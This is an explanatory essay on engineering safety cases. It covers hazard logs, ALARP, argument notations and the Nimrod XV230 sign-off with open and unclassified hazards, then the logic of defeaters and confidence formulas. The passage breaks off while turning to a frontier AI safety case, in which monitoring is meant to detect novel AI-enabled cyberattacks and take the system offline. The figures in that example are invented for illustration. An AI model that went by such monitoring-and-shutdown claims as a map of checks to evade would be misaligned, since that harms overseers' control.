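# Unquantified and unclassified hazards in safety cases

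## What a safety case claims and how a hazard can be left unresolved

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers and operators write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms, medical devices and military aircraft, usually to convince a regulator or another outside party. The idea grew out of accidents, including three in Britain that Hawkins (2025) names in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that operators under older regimes could claim safety by showing that they had met the regulator's prescriptive rules, whereas newer regimes require them to supply the safety argument.

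The definition includes the word "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the author must appeal to some agreed notion of tolerable risk. It includes "given environment" because almost anything is unsafe somewhere, which Kelly illustrates by inviting readers to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe.

Kelly also stresses the difference between argument and evidence, and points out that a firm can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case. He had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how individual failures combine into an accident) but very little explanation of what the fault trees were supposed to establish.

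### From one claim to many

A safety case has a top-level claim that everything else in it has to support. The usual way to support this claim is to address the hazards one at a time. In Hawkins's example, the top-level claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. He first defines the terms. A design document specifies the pump, a user's guide specifies what counts as routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a British legal test. He then gives each known hazard its own claim. The hazards are blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Each claim is divided into smaller ones until a test report or an analysis can support every one directly.

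Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, works through a control system with three hazards in the same way. Formal verification (a mathematical proof about the design) supports the claim that the engineers have eliminated the first hazard. Fault-tree analysis supports the claims that the second has a probability below one in a million per year and the third a probability below one in a thousand.

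Many authors draw this structure as a diagram, and two notations are widely used. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, a claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it, and a circle holds a "solution", a reference to a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard, has much the same elements, with plainer names. Rushby finds that the two differ mostly in emphasis. CAE authors are supposed to state and justify each step from sub-claims to claim, whereas GSN authors may leave a step unexplained when they think it obvious, and he worries that readers will then fill in different reasons.

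Neither notation makes an argument true, as the British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) explicitly warns. But a diagram can show that something is missing, so an author can issue a safety case with a gap marked in it. A hollow diamond under a GSN goal means that the author has left that claim undeveloped. The key to the diagrams in the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), written for a Royal Air Force strike aircraft, includes a symbol for a goal that "lacks credible supporting argument or evidence".

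### Hazard, risk and the hazard log

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase or asbestos dust in the air. A risk has two parts, a likelihood and an effect. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own inspectors, states that neither part makes sense without the other. The size of the effect is the severity. The likelihood can be a probability, a frequency or a word such as "negligible".

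Safety teams commonly combine severity and likelihood on a risk matrix, a grid with one along each side. In the American military version, MIL-STD-882E, as presented in slides from the NDIA (the US defence industry's association), a catastrophic mishap that happens frequently is rated "High", and a negligible one at the same frequency is rated "Medium". A code such as 3D stands for one severity category and one probability level, so a team that lacks either cannot place a hazard on the matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) uses the resulting risk classes to sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The ministry's *Safety Risk Matrices* adds that, strictly speaking, the matrix ranks accidents, because a hazard has only the potential for harm. "A catastrophic hazard" is shorthand for a hazard that could lead to a catastrophic accident.

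ALARP is the test of whether a team has reduced a risk far enough. It goes back to the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of the risk weighs it against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1m to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not. The test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice exceeds the benefit, and the bigger the risk, the greater the disproportion the owner must show. It still falls well short of requiring zero risk, and HSE tells its staff to expect that harm will sometimes follow from a risk that is ALARP.

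The hazard log is the running record of each identified hazard, its assessment, its controls and its status. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), an entry includes a description of the hazard, the severity category of the related accident, a predicted probability, and either the action that will reduce the risk or the reason for taking none. The ministry wants each hazard to stay "open", and any ALARP argument to stay provisional, until somebody confirms that all the controls are satisfactorily complete. This can take years, because a control might be an operating procedure that nobody writes until long after the designers first identify the hazard. Nobody may delete an entry, so a hazard that turns out not to matter stays in the log as closed, marked "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the justification.

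Under the ministry's procedure, nobody should declare equipment operational, or even use it in a trial where it could present a hazard, while it carries risks that are not formally ALARP. The procedure allows an exception for military use, where an authority may, under strict guidelines, declare a risk ALARP with controls still outstanding. Kelly quotes a real industrial safety case in a similar position, which proposed operating limits against one hazard during tests while data was gathered on how serious the problem was. People do sign safety cases with hazards still unresolved, as they did for the Nimrod, an RAF aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

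### Unidentified, unclassified, unquantified, open

In an invented example, a small firm wants to fly a survey drone over a town. Its hazard log has ten entries, H1 to H10, and the last three are still open. The firm closed the first seven by assessing each risk, fitting the controls, confirming that they work, and recording why the remaining risk is ALARP.

H8 is a battery fire. The firm classes it as catastrophic because a burning drone could come down on a crowd. Its engineers have designed a fix but have not tested it. H9 is the loss of the radio link near a hospital helipad. Someone logged it after a site visit, but nobody has yet worked out how bad it would be. The drone might hover harmlessly until the link returns, or drift into the path of an air ambulance. H10 is an error in the vision software the drone uses to avoid obstacles. The firm classes it as hazardous, one step below catastrophic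 on the severity scale it has borrowed from aviation. Controls are in place, but the firm has no defensible figure for how often the software goes wrong, and its staff cannot agree whether the assessment is finished without one.

| Hazard | Severity class | What is missing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 to H7 | Assigned | Nothing | Closed |
| H8, battery fire | Catastrophic | A test of the fix | Open |
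| H9, lost radio link near helipad | None | Any judgement of severity | Unclassified and open |
| H10, vision software error | Hazardous | A defensible likelihood | Unquantified and open |

Work on a hazard can stop at different points, which people often obscure by describing every unresolved hazard as "outstanding". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk and Impact Assessment* sets out the procedures in order: identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate that risk against the ALARP test, reduce it, and formally accept it.

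A hazard is unidentified if nobody has listed it. It is unclassified if the team has listed it but not placed it in any severity or risk class. It is unquantified if the team knows its severity but has no defensible number for its likelihood. A hazard is open if its assessment or controls are unfinished, whatever the reason.

These conditions can overlap. An unclassified hazard is always open, because its assessment is incomplete, but an open hazard may already be classified, as H8 is. An unquantified hazard could in principle be closed. Both HSE and the Ministry of Defence accept likelihoods in words, so a firm could assess H10 as "remote", place it on the matrix and close the entry without producing a number, though whether it should is disputed.

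An unidentified hazard is the only kind that has no entry to mark as open. If a pilot reports tomorrow that gulls attack the drone, the firm will add an entry, H11, which is open and unclassified, but the drone will be no more dangerous than it is today.

The distinctions matter because the three open hazards need different remedies, which a regulator could not infer from a count alone. H8 needs a test. H9 needs an analysis, which may show that the hazard is trivial or that it is serious enough to ground the drone. H10 may need data that nobody can collect in a reasonable time.

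### The completeness gap

If the firm does all that work and closes all ten entries, it can claim that it has acceptably mitigated every identified hazard. It still cannot conclude that the drone is safe to fly, because the drone may have hazards that are not in the log. To draw that conclusion, the firm also needs the premise that the log includes every hazard the drone actually has.

Safety engineers know that the argument relies on identifying every hazard, and they usually write that premise down. In the sample diagram in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, it reads "All hazards are completely and correctly identified". SCSC has a slightly softer version, limited to credible hazards. In both diagrams the premise is an assumption, which SCSC defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. That is an odd status for a premise on which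 the whole step from the hazards to the top-level claim depends.

Hawkins and colleagues want a separate "confidence argument" attached to the hazard list, to show why the list suits this system in this setting and why a sceptic should trust the process that produced it. Whoever writes the argument must also look for remaining gaps in knowledge and explain why they are too small to cause concern. Rushby dislikes parts of this scheme and prefers to treat "the only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3" as a premise like any other, supported by a description of the hazard analysis and a reason to believe that the method finds all the hazards. In practice the two approaches require much the same evidence. It concerns the quality of the search for hazards, and a good search can make a missing hazard less likely but cannot rule one out.

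Rushby also notes that a list can include every individual hazard and still miss combinations of them. The drone's list might include a battery fire and a lost radio link but omit the two happening together, which is a separate hazard because the pilot can no longer steer the burning drone away from people.

The points above apply to a log with every entry closed. While any entry is open, the argument fails a step earlier, because the premise that the firm has acceptably mitigated every identified hazard is false. Even if the lost link in H9 later turns out to be harmless, a safety case has to rest on what the firm can show at the time. The top-level claim may still be true. In GSN, the sub-claims, if true, are sufficient for the claim above them, and when one fails, the claim loses that support but isn't thereby false.

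Searching hard for hazards makes a team's list more complete but, at least for a while, fills its log with open entries. A log can also have every entry closed because the team hardly looked. A short list of open hazards is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how hard the team searched.

SCSC advises an author who cannot close out an argument to search for more evidence and, if that fails, to weaken the claim. The author rewrites the lowest claim so that the available evidence supports it, then works back up, revising the claims that depend on it. For the drone, the top claim might become "safe to fly over open farmland, away from the hospital", which is defensible but not what the firm wanted to claim.

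Engineers disagree about whether the manager responsible for the drone may sign a form stating that it is "safe to fly" when seven hazards are closed and three are open. Some would forbid it because they consider an open hazard a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim. Others would let her sign a narrower statement if she declares the open hazards and somebody with the authority to do so accepts them. Some would have her treat H9 as catastrophic until the firm has ruled that out, and some think an argument about H10 can be good enough without a number.

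## The Nimrod safety case, signed off with hazards open and unclassified

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in 1969. The fleet's safety case was completed in 2005. Its hazard log included, as entry H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the hot-air duct where XV230's fire started.

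In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had assured itself that the Nimrod was safe, and to assess responsibility for any failures. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised ten people by name and the organisations they worked for. Its summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

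### The fire

Eleven minutes after XV230 finished taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday. They last made radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above them reported the explosion.

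The fire began in the starboard No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment that is not supposed to contain fuel. The cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air, ran through it. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He was less certain how the fuel got there, but thought the most likely source was a tank that overflowed during refuelling, and the next most likely a leaking pipe coupling. The danger built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack that drew on it in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

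If the fuel did come from an overflow, no part of the aircraft had failed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator the MOD set up after the accident, notes that the duct and the valve that let the fuel out both operated as designed. Engineers who asked only which parts might break could therefore have missed the hazard of putting two working parts too close together.

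### A safety case for an aircraft already in service

Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun when the MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology firm, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance.

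A new aircraft can stay on the ground until its safety case is finished, but the Nimrod had been flying for more than thirty years and kept flying while its safety case was being written. An open hazard therefore did not delay anything. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because of its long record, and he thought this assumption had reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise.

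BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of them it offered only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required. If all the unclassified hazards were also open, as they should have been, BAE Systems had classified only about a quarter of the open ones. Hazard H73 was both open and unclassified, although it concerned fire, fuel and a hot pipe inside the fuselage.

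"Further work" is a poor hazard log entry because it doesn't specify what work the hazard needs or whether anyone should restrict flying in the meantime. A reader could think the engineers had examined the hazard and found only minor work left to do, though they had not properly assessed H73.

The entries that BAE Systems did complete were not reliable either. The Military Aviation Authority compares several of the safety case's statements about the fire zone with the real aircraft:

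| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply the extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some of the ducting |
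| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the figure in the last row was meant for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly about 26 million hours a year to produce a leak every fortnight. The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss could have corrected most of these statements, but they were not involved in preparing the safety case. Few people at Kinloss even knew it existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

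### The handover

BAE Systems presented its work to the MOD team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave them the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. He held three of its managers primarily responsible: the chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader, and the flight systems and avionics manager. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes his finding that the flight systems and avionics manager "was prepared to see the customer be given a deliberately misleading impression". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

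However, the reports BAE Systems delivered still included the open hazards. A customer reading carefully would have found them, but the MOD team missed them. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task with too little supervision, had not followed its own safety management plan, and had not appointed a proper independent safety adviser to audit the result.

QinetiQ's job as independent adviser was to catch what the other two missed, but it had never clarified what that role involved. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports, contrary to the applicable regulations and standards. The Independent reports the finding that QinetiQ's task manager signed off the reports or approved the signing without reading them.

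QinetiQ's signature was therefore no evidence that the aircraft was safe, but it made the safety case look stronger because anyone who saw it would assume that a second set of engineers had checked the first set's work. The MOD team and QinetiQ could each take reassurance from the other's approval, although neither had properly examined the analysis.

### How H73 became "Tolerable"

The MOD team then "sentenced" the hazards that BAE Systems had left, the Review's term for deciding how serious each risk was and what to do about it. Haddon-Cave called the basis for these decisions "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The team classed H73 as "Tolerable", the middle of the MOD's three classes.

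According to the journalist Elizabeth Clifford-Marsh, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest into the deaths that his team and BAE Systems had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Another news report, copied into the online forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004.

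An explosion in the fuselage would clearly be severe, so H73's place on the risk matrix depended on its likelihood. The safety case also described fuel pipe leaks as "improbable" and claimed that in-service data supported this. In fact, leaks were more common than that, crews used the duct for more than starting the engines, and the bay had no fire suppression system. Someone who was wrong about all three could reasonably have concluded that the risk was tolerable. The team needed someone to inspect the aircraft and its repair records, because a meeting about the log could not uncover these errors.

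### Leaving a hazard open, hiding it and closing it on paper

BAE Systems left hazard H73 open and unclassified, and hid from its customer how much of the hazard log was in the same state. The MOD team then closed the question without a sound assessment.

While H73 was open and unclassified, its log entry was at least accurate, since anyone who read it could see that no one had assessed the hazard properly. Engineers who consider an open hazard a defeater would conclude that nobody was then entitled to call the Nimrod safe, and it is hard to disagree. It is harder to say whether the RAF should also have stopped flying it. That question came up again after the accident, when the coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the MOD had carried out certain repairs. Haddon-Cave, the safety case's harshest critic, thought the coroner had misunderstood "as low as reasonably practicable". He would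 have issued an urgent interim report if he had doubted the fleet's immediate airworthiness, but he never found it necessary. He evidently did not think that every unfinished repair was a reason to ground the aircraft.

The concealment matters most to those who would accept a limited claim, provided that the author declares the open hazards and someone with authority accepts them. Nobody in the MOD could knowingly accept the risk from H73 in 2004, because BAE Systems had given the impression that the work was complete. If BAE Systems had said plainly that the fire hazard at the duct was unassessed, a senior officer might have stopped crews from using the duct in flight, or suspended air-to-air refuelling, until the engineers had done the analysis. But the concealment does not explain everything, because the MOD team knew that some hazards remained by the time it classified them, and it had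 the entry for H73. Disclosure would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to treat that entry as a warning.

Marking a hazard "Tolerable" without investigating it probably did the most harm, because later readers would assume that somebody had investigated it. If the entry had stayed open, they could have seen that it still needed work. A rule against sign-off with open hazards would not have prevented this, and might have encouraged it, because the easiest way for a busy team to comply is to reclassify whatever remains. There should also be a rule specifying what evidence a team must have before it can close an entry.

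Precautionary classification would have helped with H73 at the handover. If BAE Systems had been required to treat this fire hazard as catastrophic until it could show otherwise, H73 would have been near the top of the list instead of among the unfinished items. But the rule would have applied to all of the 30% of hazards that BAE Systems had left unclassified, and a project team faced with so many supposedly catastrophic hazards might have stopped taking the label seriously. The protection would also have ended as soon as the team assigned its own classification, unless the rule required good evidence for lowering one.

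The leak rate is relevant to the dispute over whether a hazard needs a number. "Once in a million flying hours" looks like the product of careful analysis, and it made a false conclusion seem precise. Someone who believes that a sound argument doesn't need a number might cite it as an example of the harm a bad number can do. But the figure was specific enough for anyone with the leak records to refute, unlike the word "improbable".

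Finishing H73 might not have uncovered every hazard. The safety case did not identify the danger from the valve just ahead of the dry bay, although the Military Aviation Authority points out that the RAF already knew from experience that fuel could escape there during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and re-enter through joints and seals. If Haddon-Cave was right about the overflow, the fuel that destroyed XV230 took a route that the safety case had never listed. His claim that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft is still plausible, because engineers who recognised that the duct was hot, exposed and running throughout the flight could have dealt with the source of ignition, protecting the aircraft whatever route the fuel took.

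### The "Risk Case"

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but said the military system had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The Review recommended that the MOD keep the safety case but rename it a "Risk Case", to remind everyone that its purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

Each type of aircraft would have one short Risk Case covering its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The regulator would own the Risk Case, and would write and maintain it with the armed services instead of paying industry to do so. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role. Haddon-Cave summed up the qualities he wanted in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

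The new name also reflected advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared. They pointed out that organisations normally release systems with limitations. In their view a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should indicate where remedial action is still needed. The Nimrod safety case could not truthfully have made that claim either, because nobody had controlled the risk from H73. But an author who had to list the remaining work would have found it harder to hand over a log with 40% of the hazards open without mentioning them.

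The Ministry of Defence first responded by appointing an air marshal to the new post of Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer, and it set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* compared the ministry's actions with the Review's recommendations.

The ministry accepted the single, concise, through-life document, but the name "risk case" did not last. The Defence Secretary's 2009 response used the term "platform risk cases", whereas the regulations that followed used "safety cases", and the authority's current manual still calls the document an Air System Safety Case. The manual also keeps the older form of the claim, that the aircraft "is safe for a given application" in a given environment.

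The ministry agreed "in principle" with the Review's recommendation on ownership but adopted a different arrangement. The Military Aviation Authority checks each safety case at the start and audits it throughout the aircraft's life, but does not own it. The front-line commands manage it. There is a good argument for this arrangement, because a regulator that owned the safety cases would end up auditing its own work, and independence was one of the Review's four guiding principles.

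The ministry adopted a common four-by-four risk matrix for military aviation, but did not create the single risk register that Haddon-Cave wanted. Instead, duty holders, the senior officers accountable for each aircraft's operation, keep a register for each aircraft type. The MAA External Audit Panel counted that recommendation as complete, but noted that consistency between the registers was still "work in progress".

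The new regulations did not quickly change old habits. According to the manual, the authority's own audits found that people in military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. Equipment support teams had often run the process with little involvement from others, and many safety cases collected evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint in 2009.

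### Replies and objections

On the day the report was published, BAE Systems stated that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel was indeed uncertain. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had considered an overflow and a leaking coupling equally probable, while Haddon-Cave favoured the overflow and thought the coroner's finding was wrong. But BAE Systems did not address the more damaging finding, about what its managers had told the MOD in 2004, and that finding does not depend on where the fuel came from. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* carried a report two days after publication that the families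 were considering corporate manslaughter charges against both firms.

Other critics think Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique, traces the decline of the airworthiness system to an RAF policy drawn up in 1987 and issued in January 1988. It accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring audits and reports that would have shown this, and of dating the failures from 1998 instead. It also defends Baber, arguing that under the regulations he should have inherited a Nimrod safety case continuously maintained by his predecessors, and that by commissioning one he did more to meet his legal obligations than they had. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, objects that the people named in the Review had no right of reply.

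Haddon-Cave did not attribute the failures to these officers alone. Chapter 13 of his Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes an organisation ordered to cut its costs by 20% while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on it. Baber told him in an interview that he had felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a layer of senior supervision above him. The interview gave Baber some chance to present his account, whether or not he could answer the finished criticisms. Haddon-Cave concluded that the pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

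His starting date of 1998 is open to question on his own evidence. In July of that year an RAF review team reported that the Nimrod force already had low manning, declining experience and too much work for its resources. MOD officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Staffing and experience decline gradually, so at least part of the problem must have predated the cuts of the following years. It is harder to establish how far the problem went back to a 1987 policy, because that connection is asserted more than demonstrated. Even if the critics are right about the date, their argument is about how many people should share the blame. It does not affect the findings that BAE Systems hid the open hazards and that the MOD team misclassified H73.

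## The view that an open hazard defeats the safety claim

On the strict view, nobody had grounds to call the Nimrod safe while its fire hazard was open, however well the engineers had dealt with the other hazards in the log. A claim that a system is safe covers every hazard it has, because any one of them can cause an accident.

Evidence about the nine hazards also does not help anyone guess what the tenth is like. The drone firm may have excellent evidence on H1 to H7, but none of it is relevant to what the drone would do if it lost its radio link near the helipad.

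Rushby observes that a claim in a safety case needs all of its supporting subclaims to be true. Goodenough (2015) goes further in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, giving the presence of a hazard as an example of why a safety claim can't be true. Taken literally, this would mean that no useful machine could be called safe, since they all have hazards. The defensible version is that an uncontrolled hazard contradicts the claim, and that nobody can show an open hazard is under control.

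On the strict view, the person signing is not entitled to assert that the drone is safe while H9 is unassessed, even if the drone is in fact safe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of the system, its hazards and how the designers have eliminated or mitigated them. A firm that has not assessed H9 does not have that understanding.

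### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to safety cases. Under their method, now usually called eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons to doubt that the system is safe and tries to eliminate them one by one.

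Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim itself may be false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even from good evidence. Suppose the drone firm tests its fix for battery fires. A battery that catches fire anyway would rebut the claim that the fix works. A faulty temperature sensor on the test rig would undermine the result. Testing only new batteries, when the firm's pilots will fly with old ones, would undercut the inference from the test to the claim.

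On this account, confidence is the absence of doubt, and it grows as the author eliminates doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express it in *Eliminative Induction* as a count, "i out of n", instead of a probability. If the drone's ten hazards were the only doubts, the firm would have eliminated seven out of ten. That does not mean the drone is 70% likely to be safe. The count would be the same if the three remaining hazards were trivial, and would drop to seven out of eleven if the firm added the gulls to its log as H11.

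Nothing in the count itself forbids a manager from signing at seven out of ten. The strictness comes from the logic of the negative claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, point out that turning a safety claim into its negative changes every "and" into an "or". The drone is safe if H1 is under control, and H2 is under control, and so on to H10. It is unsafe if H1 is out of control, or H2 is, or any of the others. To refute a statement of that form, the firm has to refute every part of it, and a single surviving part is enough to keep "the drone is unsafe" alive. (This assumes that losing control of any one hazard really would make the drone unsafe, which the author has to justify separately.)

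A safety case that eliminates every doubt still falls slightly short of proving safety, because its list of hazards may be incomplete. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the remaining claim as "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

### How "unsupported" passes up the argument

Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City University in London, and John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI International, developed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. Its users mostly argue for safety directly, but they must also look for defeaters and record how they dealt with them. According to its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a finished case should be sound and "indefeasible", not merely plausible. An indefeasible case is so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. A case with an open hazard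 fails that test, because the missing assessment could change the decision.

Assurance 2.0 treats a safety case as something close to a logical proof. Each step has the form "if all these subclaims are true, the claim above them is true". Most steps also need a side-claim, a condition that makes the step valid. When a step divides a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

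Every claim has one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues' rules apply to the drone as follows.

1. The top-level claim is that the drone is safe to fly over the town. Below it are ten subclaims, each stating that the risk from one hazard is acceptable, and the side-claim that H1 to H10 are all the hazards there are.
2. An engineer attaches a defeater to the subclaim for H9: "Nobody has worked out what happens if the link fails near the helipad." Nobody has investigated it yet, so there is no argument or evidence beneath it, and its status is unsupported.
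3. An unsupported defeater makes the claim it points at unsupported too. This overrides any evidence in that claim's favour.
4. A claim is true only if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. If any of them is unsupported, so is the claim above. The top-level claim is therefore unsupported.

In a larger safety case, the last step repeats at every level up to the top claim, no matter how many other subclaims are true. The engineer does not have to voice the doubt, because a subclaim with no argument or evidence beneath it is unsupported by default.

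Suppose the firm now investigates H9. If the analysis shows that the drone always hovers until the link returns, the defeater is false and has no effect on the argument. If the drone instead drifts towards the helipad, the defeater is true, but the subclaim for H9 remains "unsupported" rather than false, because an ordinary defeater may call a claim into question without strictly contradicting it. An author who wants the subclaim to become false has to use an "exact" defeater, which states the subclaim's precise negation.

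Even a false subclaim only leaves the top-level claim unsupported, which could still be true. Concluding that the drone is unsafe because one subclaim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

As a result, one label covers both an unfinished argument and an argument with a known flaw. A regulator would have to read the defeater itself, not just the top of the diagram, to tell whether the firm still had to analyse the lost link or had found that the drone flies into air ambulances.

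Much also depends on the wording of the top-level claim. If it is "the system is safe", then "unsupported" means that the author has more work to do. If it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", Bloomfield and colleagues note that an outsider should read "unsupported" as "false". Someone who signs a safety case is surely making both claims, since the signature is meant to let other people rely on the argument.

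A defeater can also undermine the side-claim. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has installed a new light, and the author has shown that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A critic objects that these checks are not enough, because any of the three might work today and fail soon. The author answers the objection for the bulb, which is a long-life LED, but nobody has examined how long the switch and the wiring will last. Because the objection is not fully answered, the side-claim is unsupported, and so is the claim that the light is in order, although all three original subclaims are still true.

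### Lowering confidence instead of cancelling the claim

A manager may find these rules unhelpful because they give a safety case with one small gap the same label as one that has barely been started. An alternative is to assign each claim a probability, so that an open hazard reduces confidence in the top-level claim without defeating it.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to combine the probabilities. Take a claim C that rests on a side-claim W and one subclaim S, and treat C as true when both are true. Then

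P(C) = P(W and S) = P(W) × P(S, given W).

If W and S are independent, knowing that W is true makes no difference to the probability of S, and the last term is simply P(S). With n subclaims the same reasoning leads to the product rule:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S1) × P(S2) × … × P(Sn).

The other method starts from doubt, which is one minus confidence. C is in doubt if W fails or S fails, so

P(not C) = P(not W) + P(not S) − P(both fail).

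Dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side bigger, so the doubt in C is at most the sum of the doubts in W and S. For any number of subclaims, confidence in C is at least one minus the sum of all the doubts, which is the sum-of-doubts bound.

Suppose the drone firm is 99% confident in each of its ten subclaims and in the completeness of its list. The product rule gives 0.99 to the eleventh power, or about 0.90, and the sum-of-doubts bound is 0.89. But the firm has not assessed H9, so it has no basis for 99% or any other figure. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a strict assessor would give zero to a claim with a defeater pointing at it, which would also reduce the top-level claim to zero. Their software also lets the user leave the figure unchanged or choose something in between. The drone's overall figure is 0.90 if the firm leaves H9 at 99%, 0.45 if it picks 50%, and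 zero if it picks zero, so the result depends almost entirely on a number the firm made up.

### What the formulas give for a cyber-misuse argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both formulas on part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The safety case was an "inability" argument, which tried to show that the system lacks the ability to cause harm by helping people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment they used supports the claim that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Seven parts of the fragment need a probability, and the researchers invented these figures to illustrate the method.

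| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
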